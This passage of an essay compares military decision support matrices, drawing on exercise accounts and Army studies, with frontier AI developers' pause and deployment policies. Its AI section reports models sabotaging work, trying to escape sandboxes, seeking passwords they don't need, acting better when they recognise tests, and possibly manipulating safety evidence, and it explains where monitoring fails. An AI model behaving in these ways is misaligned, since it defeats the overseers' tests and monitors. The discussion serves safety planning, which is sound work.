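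Detail has drawbacks here too. The Army Leader's *Problem with Planning*, by a former British officer, criticizes synchronization matrices so detailed that they list what the enemy will do and when. The Marine Corps warns that a plan whose parts depend too closely on one another is easy to damage and hard to repair. If the battalion gives every line in the southern block a clock time and the enemy arrives half an hour late, someone has to correct them all. Measuring times from the commander's decision avoids most of that work.

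## Using the chart in the operation and judging whether it is any good

After the battalion issues its order, someone has to check incoming reports against the matrix and make sure the commander is awake when a decision is due. The staff also has to notice when the matrix no longer fits the battle.

### Rehearsing the decisions

According to an essay that Alex reprints, the staff should refine the template during the rehearsal and issue it no later than the last intelligence update before the battle. In a typical rehearsal, leaders stand around a large map or a model of the ground, and each explains what their unit does at every stage.

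If the battalion rehearses only the northern plan, it practices what everyone already understands. The XO should also read out a report of bridging trucks at the southern fork and ask each leader what happens next and how long it takes. Suppose the reserve company's commander says that the vehicles are parked facing north and need five minutes to turn around on the narrow track. The lead time with the early alert grows from 55 minutes to 60, and the decision point moves from 11 km to 12 km from the TAI. If the enemy passes the fork at 0300, the battalion commander would have to decide by 0320, just as the S2's assessment arrives. The company can fix this by parking the vehicles facing the other way.

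Rehearsing an unclear report, such as "engines near the fork, too foggy to see", is also useful because the staff can find out before the operation whether the S2 and the XO agree on how much to rely on it.

### Who watches and who wakes the commander

In *Saber Junction 25*, Neal (2026) writes that the XO should run the current fight, the S3 should run planning for the next one, and the commander should handle decisions and the transitions between the two. Neal commanded the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Saber Junction 25, an Army exercise in Germany. The regiment's S3 got drawn into the current fight and never fully managed the planning, while the XO filled gaps instead of taking clear control of the command post.

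The battalion's XO should therefore own the matrix during the battle, with a named officer for when the XO is asleep. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025) suggests "decision point cards" for reviewing the information behind each decision. For the southern move, the card might look like this at 0310:

| Condition | Status | Last report |
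|---|---|---|
| Chance of a southern attack above 67% | Unknown: trucks reported at the fork, S2 checking | First scout team, 0300 |
| Reserve uncommitted and able to fight (must) | Met | Reserve company, 0245 |
| Track clear (must) | Unknown | Engineers, 2330 |
| Mortars in range | Met | Mortar platoon, 0230 |

"Unknown" has to be a separate entry. The engineers reported a clear track almost four hours ago, and if the XO marks the condition as met, nobody will ask them again, even though the 15 minutes left are enough time to call.

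Warning the commander takes time too. After 36 hours of preparing a defense, Neal reviewed the matrix with the staff, asked them to wake him if they neared the decision to commit the counterattack force, and went to rest. He woke to small arms fire that he judged to be within 1,000 meters. By the time he got to the operations center, the force had been gone for 30 minutes and the enemy was in the regiment's rear area.

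Neal doesn't explain why nobody woke him, or whether committing the force earlier would have stopped the enemy. He blames the indicators and conditions, which did not support the decisions the regiment had to make. But staff who are told to wake the commander when a decision is near also have to judge what "near" means.

Suppose the battalion's commander needs 15 minutes to wake up, reach the command post and hear the facts. If the XO waits for the S2's assessment at 0320 before sending for the commander, the commander decides at 0335 and the company arrives at 0430, ten minutes after the enemy. The XO therefore has to send for the commander at the first sighting, before anyone knows whether it is correct. The matrix should list a warning event next to each latest time, such as "wake the commander when any vehicle reaches the southern fork". Some of these calls will be false alarms, but each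 will lose the commander only 15 minutes of sleep.

The matrix should also name who decides if the commander can't be reached. Neal concludes that a commander can't be present for every decision. The battalion commander could authorize the XO to send the company south if the S2 puts the chance of a southern attack above 67% and both musts are met. The commander would keep the decision to withdraw, which also needs brigade's agreement.

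### When events fit no row

Real reports often meet some of the conditions for two actions. By 0310, for example, the scouts may have seen trucks at the southern fork while six tanks have crossed the line on the northern road, but the trigger there requires ten. Alex expects this and leaves the choice to the commander's judgment, based on the state of both forces and what the enemy seems likely to do next. That is reasonable, but the XO can still help by saying which missing condition would decide between the two actions and whether anyone can report on it before 0325.

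At other times the chart doesn't cover what happens in the battle. The U.S. Army has a shorter procedure for this, the *rapid decision-making and synchronization process*, in which the staff looks for one workable answer in time rather than comparing several plans. The staff compares the situation with the order, determines what kind of decision, if any, is needed, develops a course of action, checks and refines it, and carries it out. The Army distinguishes an *execution decision*, which starts something already planned, from an *adjustment decision*, which changes the order to deal with something the staff didn't expect.

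Suppose the drone finds about 100 enemy soldiers walking through the woods between the two roads:

1. *Compare.* The order assumes that the enemy will use a road.
2. *Determine.* The soldiers could come out behind the northern company within an hour, so the commander has to act. No prepared branch covers this, so it is an adjustment decision.
3. *Develop.* The commander proposes sending one of the reserve company's platoons to block the path out of the woods.
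4. *Check.* The S3 confirms that the platoon can get there in 20 minutes. The officer who directs the mortars makes sure that they won't fire on it.
5. *Carry out.* The S3 issues the order and tells both forward companies.

The XO then has to update the other rows of the matrix, because the reserve is now a platoon short. The commander may no longer consider it strong enough for the southern move, and it might not be able to delay the enemy during a withdrawal. If the staff solves the problem in the woods but leaves those rows unchanged, it could later order an action that the company can't perform.

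Army observers have seen larger headquarters struggle with this kind of adjustment. The U.S. Army (2024) reported that units in fiscal year 2023 exercises had no system for changing their operational framework during execution. The framework divides the battlefield into areas and makes a headquarters responsible for each.

### The questions the 1st Armored Division forgot to change

A staff can change its plan but keep asking questions from the old one. *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025) gives an example from Warfighter 25-01, in which the 1st Armored Division's staff fought a simulated war. Salerno was the division's G35, the officer responsible for future operations.

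The division planned to win by speed, getting its armored brigades into good positions before the enemy could prepare. But a difficult river crossing slowed the brigades, and the enemy used the time to set up long-range artillery and a strong air defense. The division then changed to a slower method in which each step created the conditions for the next. Its artillery attacked the air defenses so that its helicopters could fly. The helicopters destroyed enemy artillery, which let the ground brigades advance and take land from which friendly rocket battalions could reach targets deeper in enemy territory. The division repeated this cycle until the air defenses collapsed. Then the helicopters made a massed attack and the ground brigades enveloped the enemy.

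The staff made this change without revising its FFIRs, the questions about the division's own force. It assessed the operation daily, and the intelligence collection officer regularly updated the questions about the enemy. But nobody deliberately re-examined the assumptions behind the FFIRs until the division's leaders ordered a review halfway through the exercise.

At first the staff didn't know how to write new FFIRs. It eventually went through the warfighting functions one at a time and asked what could break the new chain of actions. The resulting list ranked problems in the artillery and aviation brigades above those in the ground brigades.

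Salerno still finds a gap in the new list. His team hadn't consulted the supply officer at the rear command post. The helicopters' effect depended on how long they could stay over the fight, which depended on refueling points close to the front. Salerno thinks continual revision would have revealed this earlier, and that securing a refueling point there would have been worth taking troops out of the close fight.

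Salerno's account of what the staff neglected is credible because he is criticizing his own team. It is less clear how much harm the old questions did. The division changed its method and gained ground while still using them, and Salerno names no decision that the commander got wrong because of them.

The battalion could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its only FFIR is about the reserve company, but once that company has gone south, the commander needs to know whether the northern company can hold alone. Barton's column of assumptions would help the XO find the rows to revise. A sensible rule is to review the whole matrix after every major decision and at each change of shift.

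The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported similar problems with decision products in the fiscal year 2024 exercises. Staffs had underdeveloped branch plans, made too little use of the commander's information requirements and decision support tools, and ran assessments that weren't focused on decisions. The Center recommends adding rows to the chart for transitions between phases. Such a row could have helped Neal's regiment, which planned its defense late, used its engineers poorly and left its obstacles incomplete in the center, where the enemy broke through at the seam between two units.

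### Preparing for several enemy plans

Alex's 2000 thesis offers an explanation for matrices that fail early in a battle. He argues that Army planning aims to choose the best plan and coordinate it closely, when the commander mainly needs help making decisions during the fight. Detailed coordination requires a single picture of what the enemy will do, so the staff names a "most likely" enemy course of action before it has good intelligence and soon treats that guess as fact. The plan then has no branches for other enemy actions, and Alex writes that it usually doesn't outlast the first engagement.

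Alex would have the staff develop one base plan that works tolerably against the most probable enemy courses of action, with branches for the rest. He calls this a "suboptimized" plan. The staff would make time for it by not developing three friendly plans to compare. Alex considers much of the time spent on those three wasted, because staffs often write a fourth once they understand the situation better.

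His model is the resident opposing force at the National Training Center, which fights the units that come there to train. Lieutenant Colonel Pete Palmer named its method *decision point tactics* in a 1996 article. The force prepares several ways to attack and writes down the conditions for each. Simplified, part of one such list reads:

| Option | Conditions for choosing it |
|---|---|
| Attack along the southern wall of the main valley | No more than three company teams defend it; the southern pass is held or blocked; more than one company team can influence the northern passes |
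| Attack through the southern pass | The pass is clear; less than a platoon defends the valley leading to it; the hills in the center are strongly held |
| Attack along the northern wall | No more than one company team defends two key positions there; the defenders' reserve is badly placed to interfere; two or more company teams are in a neighboring valley; the hills in the center are strongly held |

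A company team is a company with units of another kind attached. The conditions are well chosen because one report can rule out an option. If scouts find the southern pass open, the attack through the pass remains possible, but the attack along the southern wall doesn't meet its conditions.

The opposing force has a strong reputation, but it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from preparing several plans. Palmer lists four requirements for decision point tactics: a shared picture of the battle, successful scouting, well-trained crews and effective deception. Alex examines only the first two, because they relate directly to planning. The opposing force also fights on the same ground many times a year, against visitors who may never have seen it. A force with those advantages might win with only one plan. The center could test this by having the same force fight some battles with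 several prepared options and others with only one.

Flexibility can also increase losses. The scouts at the fork and the prepared move south reduce the battalion's expected loss by 0.4 a night. But suppose that keeping the southern move possible means holding the company farther back, so it arrives later when the attack comes from the north. Northern attacks come on 60% of nights, so the flexible plan is better only if arriving later adds less than about 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6) to the loss in each of them.

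The branch also needs a report that could justify using it. A sighting at the fork multiplies the odds of a southern attack by four. If the S2 had initially put the chance of one below a third, the sighting would have left it below the commander's threshold of 67%, and the company would have stayed north. Before preparing more branches, a staff should check that its observers could provide enough evidence to choose one.

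### A classroom trial and 32 interviews

Becker (1990), in *What Is an Adequate Decision Support System for the Operational Level*, tested two decision support systems in exercises at the School of Advanced Military Studies, where the Army trains planners. One system was for a corps and the other was for a joint task force, which combines several services. Players took both sides, instructors kept events plausible, and computer simulations helped determine the outcome of fights. The students in the seminar judged how well the systems worked.

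Unlike the battalion's matrix, Becker's has a row for each unit or function and a column for each time period. Each column covers two hours for the corps and a day for the joint task force. One row marks upcoming decisions. The matrix is closer to a synchronization matrix that includes the enemy, so the results may not apply to a table with a row for each decision.

In the corps exercise, four American divisions defended against an enemy army of five. The commander wanted to counterattack once the leading enemy division had crossed a river, but also needed to know when and where the following divisions would enter the fight. The counterattacking force had to be fast enough to cut the following divisions off from the leading one. The matrix projected the time of the counterattack 72 hours ahead and was right to within 15 minutes. Becker stresses that the matrix showed when a decision was due,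 and that the commander still had to make it.

The 15-minute result comes from one event, and it must have been partly luck because the columns were two hours wide. The students also built the system around the wishes of the student playing the commander. Becker concludes that both systems gave commanders and staffs a better understanding of the situation and helped them use time more efficiently, but no comparable staff fought the same battle without one. His criteria include whether the commander used the system and how much the staff had to modify it. These are good tests of whether the system was convenient, but they don't show that the corps fought better.

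For *Enemy Course of Action Prediction* (1995), Rector interviewed 32 planners from divisions and corps about whether they followed the Army's full planning process, how often they were short of time, and who predicted what the enemy would do. He found that most planning was short of time and that divisions had much less time than corps. Division planners combined analysis with *recognitional decision-making*, in which experienced officers recognize a familiar pattern and choose a response without comparing many alternatives.

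Rector also says that the operations planner wants to know the enemy's plan before writing a friendly one, but the intelligence planner can't predict what the enemy will do without knowing what the friendly force is doing. They pass drafts back and forth until one friendly plan matches one enemy plan, and any other plans remain sketches. This would help explain the narrow plans that Alex criticizes.

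He recommends planning against what the enemy can do and putting less effort into predicting what the enemy intends. This is good advice when the battalion's staff chooses which attacks to prepare for. It is less helpful at 0320, when the commander has one company for two roads and must judge which attack is more likely. The interviews show how planners said they worked, but they can't show whether recognition led to better decisions than analysis, or whether a matrix improved either.

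Most of the other evidence comes from officers describing exercises they took part in or observed. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's observations for fiscal year 2024 come from four Warfighter exercises. *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) draws on five more from fiscal year 2025. Trainers who have seen many staffs are well placed to notice a common failure, but they may also notice what doctrine has taught them to look for. It would help if observers recorded, for each decision in an exercise, the latest time it would still be useful, when the commander heard about it and when the commander chose. They could then compare staffs that tracked a matrix with staffs that didn't.

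### Objections to the matrix

*It makes the staff rigid.* An officer who has spent all night preparing three decisions may try to fit every report into one of them. Neal warns that even a well-prepared matrix cannot replace a commander's fighting instinct. Alex also sees the danger, but he blames plans with only one course of action and thinks decision points help because they give the commander more options. He is probably right for a staff that had no branches before, but a longer list of options can still leave out the attack the enemy makes. The battalion could add a last row for events that fit no other row, with its own sign and action. For example, if both roads are empty at 0300, the battalion would send the drone over the woods.

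*One objection is that the chart is unworkable at a high headquarters.* A corps has more units, more conditions and more people who might own a decision. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reports that staffs' displays were overloaded with data, and that responsibilities were unclear when a decision passed from planners to the officers running the current fight. The British article on decision point tactics also raises the concern that a division's branch plans could overwhelm its subordinates. Becker's exercises are at least a counterexample, since students used a matrix for both a corps and a joint task force. He argues that looking ahead matters more at that level, because large forces take longer to move.

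A corps needs more than a battalion's matrix with extra rows. The Center recommends sorting decisions by headquarters and responsible staff section, and keeping the FFIRs broad, with precise indicators under them. A corps commander would then see a handful of decisions and leave the rest to the divisions. Software could eliminate the erasing and recalculating that Becker's hand-drawn matrix required, but Becker warns that a computer can overwhelm the commander with meaningless information unless the staff sets priorities first.

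*Experienced commanders may still need the chart's lead times.* Rector's planners relied partly on recognition, and a commander who has fought many similar battles may see what is happening before the S2 finishes an assessment. In Alex's account of Austerlitz in 1805, Napoleon watched enemy troops leave the center of their line and chose the moment to attack it. Although he could see the enemy himself, he still needed the lead time, so he asked Marshal Soult how long his divisions would take to reach the heights and learned that it was 20 minutes.

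Most commanders now depend on reports about places they can't see. The battalion's commander may know from experience what trucks at the fork mean, but still needs scouts there to report them. That experience also doesn't help when the commander is asleep and a less experienced officer is on duty. An expert may need fewer written conditions, but the observers, times and prepared actions are still useful.

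### A checklist for a finished matrix

An officer who didn't write the matrix should check it before the staff issues the order and again after any major change. If a row fails the check, the staff should fix it before relying on it.

| Question | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Does each row leave the commander a real choice when the time comes? | A few scout vehicles trigger the reserve's move to the wrong road |
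| Would the signs look different under another enemy course of action? | Artillery moves forward before either attack, so seeing it doesn't help |
| Would two officers agree on whether each condition is met? | "At 60% combat power" could mean exactly 60% or anything below it |
| Can the force still act in time if the enemy is fast? | The company reaches the TAI after the enemy |
| Does a named person track each condition and report "unknown"? | The XO relies on a four-hour-old report that the track is clear |
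| Is there a warning event, and a deputy who may decide? | Neal arrives 30 minutes after the counterattack force has left |
| Are the actions detailed enough to start at once? | "Commit the reserve" leaves the staff looking for a route during the attack |
| Can the force still carry out this row after the others? | Two rows count on the same reserve company |
| Do the FFIRs fit the current plan? | The 1st Armored Division changes its method but keeps its old questions |
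| Is there a prepared answer to more than one enemy plan? | The plan fails in the first engagement because it has no branches |
| Does the staff know what to do if no row fits? | Both roads are empty and nobody searches the woods |
| Does every decision belong to this headquarters? | A corps commander's display fills up with decisions that divisions should make |

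## What each part becomes in an AI pause or deployment decision

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, also has options that expire. It can postpone a training run before it starts, and it can restrict a finished model to its own staff. But once a thief has copied the *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, no later decision can undo the theft. Three frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each have a written policy for these decisions. A matrix for AI would need most of the battalion's columns and several new ones.

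| Military part | AI counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy course of action | A path by which development could go wrong | A small group uses the model to make a biological weapon |
| PIR | A question about the model or its surroundings | Could the model break out of its test environment? |
| NAI | A named measurement with an owner, a schedule and an error range | A daily check of the logs of AI agents that work inside the company |
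| Indicator | A result that is more likely on one path than on the others | An agent looks for passwords it doesn't need |
| TAI | A place where the developer can act with effect | Training run, internal use, tool access, public release |
| Friendly conditions | Safeguards, security, evaluators' access, legal authority | Outside testers have the access they asked for |
| Lead time | Time from the order to its effect | Minutes to cut off a tool, weeks to retrain a model |

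### Paths and measurements

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four dangers. A model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. It could sabotage an organization that relies on it, including the tests of its own safety. It could also automate research, especially AI research, so quickly that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready.

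These four things could all happen in the same year, whereas the battalion's enemy has to choose one road for his main attack. Their probabilities therefore don't have to add up to 100%, and a good result on one is little reassurance about the others. A developer with all its testers testing for biological weapons risks could miss the other three, just as a battalion with every scout on one road could miss an attack on another.

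Only some of the paths involve an enemy who plans and reacts, such as a thief. Nobody intends a flaw that arises in training, but a staff can still wargame both kinds of path by having one person play the thief and another play the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar way that OpenAI tests its defenses, using teams of its strongest models that try to reach the internet, escape their isolation or contact agents they are supposed to have no link to.

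The measurements come from capability tests, monitoring of internal agents, security logs, and incident reports from outside the company. Risk managers use the term *key risk indicator* for a measurement with a limit that requires action when crossed. As with the battalion's signs, the useful indicators are those that are more likely on one path than on the others. Like artillery moving forward, a rising score on a programming exam is weak evidence, because it accompanies nearly every new model. An agent that searches for passwords outside its task is much better evidence of possible sabotage.

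Each result also needs an error range. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a determined user can try more than 50 times. That range covers only chance, not the possibility that the testers failed to get the model's best work. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Those results were more like a lower limit on what the model could do.

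The same page reports that Anthropic once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. This probably improved each test, but it also left more time for a model's abilities to grow unnoticed. If a model's ability, on some scale, doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. Anthropic's present policy combines a report every three to six months with an extra analysis when a significantly more capable model appears. This is sensible for the same reason that the battalion ties its decisions to the enemy's position as well as the time.

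### Places to act

OpenAI divides a model's life into research in closed computing environments called sandboxes, use by employees, and use by outsiders, with a safety review before each new stage. These are natural TAIs, but acting at one of them won't stop every danger. For example, withholding a public release protects against misuse by customers but not against a model that sabotages research inside the company.

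Stopping a training run has the widest effect, but the developer has the least evidence at that point because the model isn't finished. By public release, the developer has far more test results but can prevent fewer harms. The battalion faced the same problem with enemy patrols, which appeared early enough to act on but revealed little.

A developer can also take a partial step. OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This resembles the reserve company's move to a crossroads because OpenAI can widen access later, though it can't as easily take back what the first customers have learned.

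Lead times vary widely between these places. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says OpenAI needs 35 seconds from the order to halt a research model's output. But if the monitor needs an hour to flag a log, an engineer needs half an hour to check it, and finding a person with authority takes another half hour, the model will have run for two hours before anyone gives the order. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in that time, so the response should be a trigger. The report describes one at OpenAI, which stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

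The developer's own conditions matter as much here as fuel does for the reserve company. Security has to be ready before training finishes, because the trained model will be worth stealing. Outside evaluators need access early enough for their findings to affect the decision. The person who orders a pause also needs the legal authority to cut off paying customers or share evidence with a government. Laws now cover some of these conditions, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union.

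"Adequate safeguards" is as poor an entry as "at 60% combat power". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 policy, criticizes the policy's sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance. A developer can be more exact. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal to build an internal method for getting past the company's own weapons filters that does at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, ahead of its target date of January 1, 2027. Someone else could check such a claim, though Anthropic assessed this one itself.

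### Fields the battalion could leave out

*The default when evidence is missing.* The battalion's reserve goes north if nobody makes a decision. A developer's default is usually to carry on, because training runs and launches have schedules and somebody has to order a pause. The threshold arithmetic from the battalion's decision shows when carrying on is a mistake. If a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 20, delay is the better choice once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If the staff put that probability at 10% before the test and the test then broke down, the developer should delay the release.

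OpenAI faced an open question of this kind in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached Critical, the top danger level in its policy. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating 25 days later. Like "unknown" on the battalion's decision card, "cannot rule out" is a useful status only if an action is listed next to it.

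*Who may overrule.* In an army, the next commander up can overrule a decision. A company's chief executive answers to a board, but also has to consider investors, customers and a launch date. It seems reasonable to let many people stop an activity and require more than one to restart it. False alarms would waste some working time, which the company could limit by keeping the first stop short.

The list of *who must be told* could include the board, evaluators, a government agency, other developers and the public, each with its own deadline. One company's incident report gives other companies data, so a company that doesn't report leaves everyone else less informed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require public disclosure of serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

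*The restart condition.* WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Two officers could easily disagree about what counts as "satisfied". A better condition would be, for example, that a named outside team spends four weeks trying to copy the weights and fails. The developer should write the condition when the pause begins, before the cost of several weeks of idle computers can influence it.

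*An expiry date.* Permission to use a model is based on the tools, users and known attacks at the time it is granted. These change, so the permission should lapse unless someone renews it. A pause also needs a review date, or it may continue out of habit, but reaching that date shouldn't automatically end the pause.

Time limits have to be long enough for the slowest observer to report. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to build its successors, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. In its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. A reviewer who took 30 days over a new model, starting on the day the wait began, would finish 16 days after the voluntary wait ended, but at least 30 days before the end of the proposed one. Fourteen days may still be enough for internal tests.

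*The response if rivals continue.* A battalion needs no such field because neighboring battalions share a commander. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, point to the competitive disadvantage of pausing without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. The entry should state which evidence about rivals counts and what it would change. For instance, a rival's release might justify more spending on defense without lowering the standard for the developer's own model. In a 2025 policy update, however, OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

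### Where the comparison is weakest

A battalion has one commander, but nobody commands the AI industry. A chief executive can pause one company's training, a board can replace the chief executive, and a government might be able to block a release in its own country. Developers and regulators could handle this by keeping separate rows for their own decisions, as a brigade and a battalion already do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, though his essay gives no values for them.

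This still leaves nobody to settle a conflict between two companies or two countries. A row such as "pause if the others pause" works only if each can see what the others are doing. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants shared standards so that a careful company doesn't fall behind. Its proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce those standards.

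A developer also has no map. The S3 could mark a decision point on the southern road, but a developer can't measure how far a model is from being dangerous. An early version of Anthropic's policy came close to such a measure, with a sixfold safety margin in scaling between a tested model and the point of danger. Anthropic later conceded that its methods couldn't predict that margin confidently and relied on rough estimates.

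OpenAI's proposed scale is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. The company would use it together with other tests to set common thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. The report also says that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code.

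A developer has an advantage over the battalion because it controls many of the events. A model can't begin internal work or get internet access until the developer allows it, so the developer can put its decision points at these steps without forecasting when they will happen. This doesn't help with a theft, a rival's release, or a model that causes harm during training, since these can happen before a review.

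Evidence about a model also tends to build up gradually, whereas bridging trucks are either at the fork or not. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

The wording of that threshold shows the difficulty. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency together normally improve a model ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an improvement of about 81-fold. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated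 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly thanks to AI. METR used a different baseline and one kind of task, so careful readers could disagree about whether this crossed the threshold.

A developer can respond in steps as the estimated probability of a crossing rises, for example by adding monitoring at 5%, restricting internal use at 20% and stopping at 50%. The opposing force at the National Training Center narrowed its plans similarly. Each new model may still be only slightly riskier than the last, so that no single step seems to justify a stop. An expiry date helps a little, because someone has to defend the total risk again, not just the latest increase.

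The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognized they were being tested and took fewer covert actions when they did. This can make a clean test result much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work, and a test catches such a model 80% of the time and never flags a harmless one. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 2%. But if a harmful model recognizes the test three times in four and then behaves well, the test catches it only 20% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 8%.

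Fog did the same to an empty report from the southern fork, but fog forms regardless of what the enemy wants. A closer comparison is a scout who may be working for the other side. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company's model Claude reviews the assessment. The report also lists undetected awareness of tests as a limitation. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it shouldn't count as an independent observer of itself.

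The usual reply is to rely less on tests and more on logs of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a frontier model has tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Monitoring works best against harm that shows up in small amounts first. If a model behaved well until one rare opportunity to cause harm, the logs would show no problem until it was too late, and adding a column to the decision matrix would not fix this.

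A matrix also assumes that one of its actions is good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level, and calls even Anthropic's standard of good practice woefully inadequate. If that is right for more advanced systems, nobody can fill in the safeguards column for them, and the only action left to list in that row is to stop.

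### The developers' policies, field by field

Of these policies, Anthropic's has the closest thing to a decision support matrix, a table that lists the company's own plans and stricter industry-wide recommendations for each of the four paths. Its form resembles an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model can do a certain thing, certain safeguards will be in place. The table has no columns for observers, deadlines or restarting, although other parts of the policy supply some of these.

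OpenAI's column below combines OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the company's later posts, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths and thresholds | Filled | Filled, with High and Critical levels |
| Measurements | Vague: Anthropic can't yet specify which tests will decide | Vague: tests at every stage, but the shared scale is only a proposal |
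| Schedule | Filled: report every three to six months, with extra analyses | Filled by event: review before each new stage |
| Who decides | Filled: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Vague: a safety advisory group "may" review, and a board committee oversees |
| Who must be told | Filled: board, trust, staff and public | Partly filled: public posts and a legal framework |
| Default without evidence | Vague: a "strong argument" for safety, mostly as advice to the industry | Partly filled: no next stage without a review |
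| Restart condition | Vague | Vague: protections must be "sufficient" |
| Expiry date | Absent, though the next report serves as a review | No date; a new stage brings a new review |
| If rivals continue | Filled | Filled: requirements may change |

Anthropic's strongest entries cover who approves and who sees each risk report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, and the chief executive approve each report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on risks rivals already pose, the board and the trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if the public version were misleading.

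Outside reviewers have less influence than this suggests. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so their comments may arrive as late as 37 days after the board gets the report. The chief executive and the officer have approved the report by then. Anthropic has to get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. It wants to move the outside review ahead of the board's, which would be an improvement.

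OpenAI has recently added *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. Requiring a safety case can make stopping the default, because a team that can't make the argument can't proceed. Much depends on who judges the argument and whether they can reject it. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also reviews a safety case before the outside launch of a model that has reached a *critical capability level*, at which the model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It also runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches that level, just as the battalion would want a named area of interest (NAI) placed to give early warning.

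The entry about rivals has changed most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge in its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

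Whether one company's pause makes matters worse depends on how much it changes what rivals do. Suppose two developers each create an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 9.8%. If one stops and the other doesn't change, the total falls to 5%. The pause increases the total only if it raises the rival's risk from 5% to more than 9.8%. That could happen if the paused company's safety research is what keeps the rival careful, but this is a strong claim, and the company making it benefits from carrying on. In defense of dropping a pledge to pause, a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives the public false confidence, and withdrawing it openly was arguably better than breaking it later.

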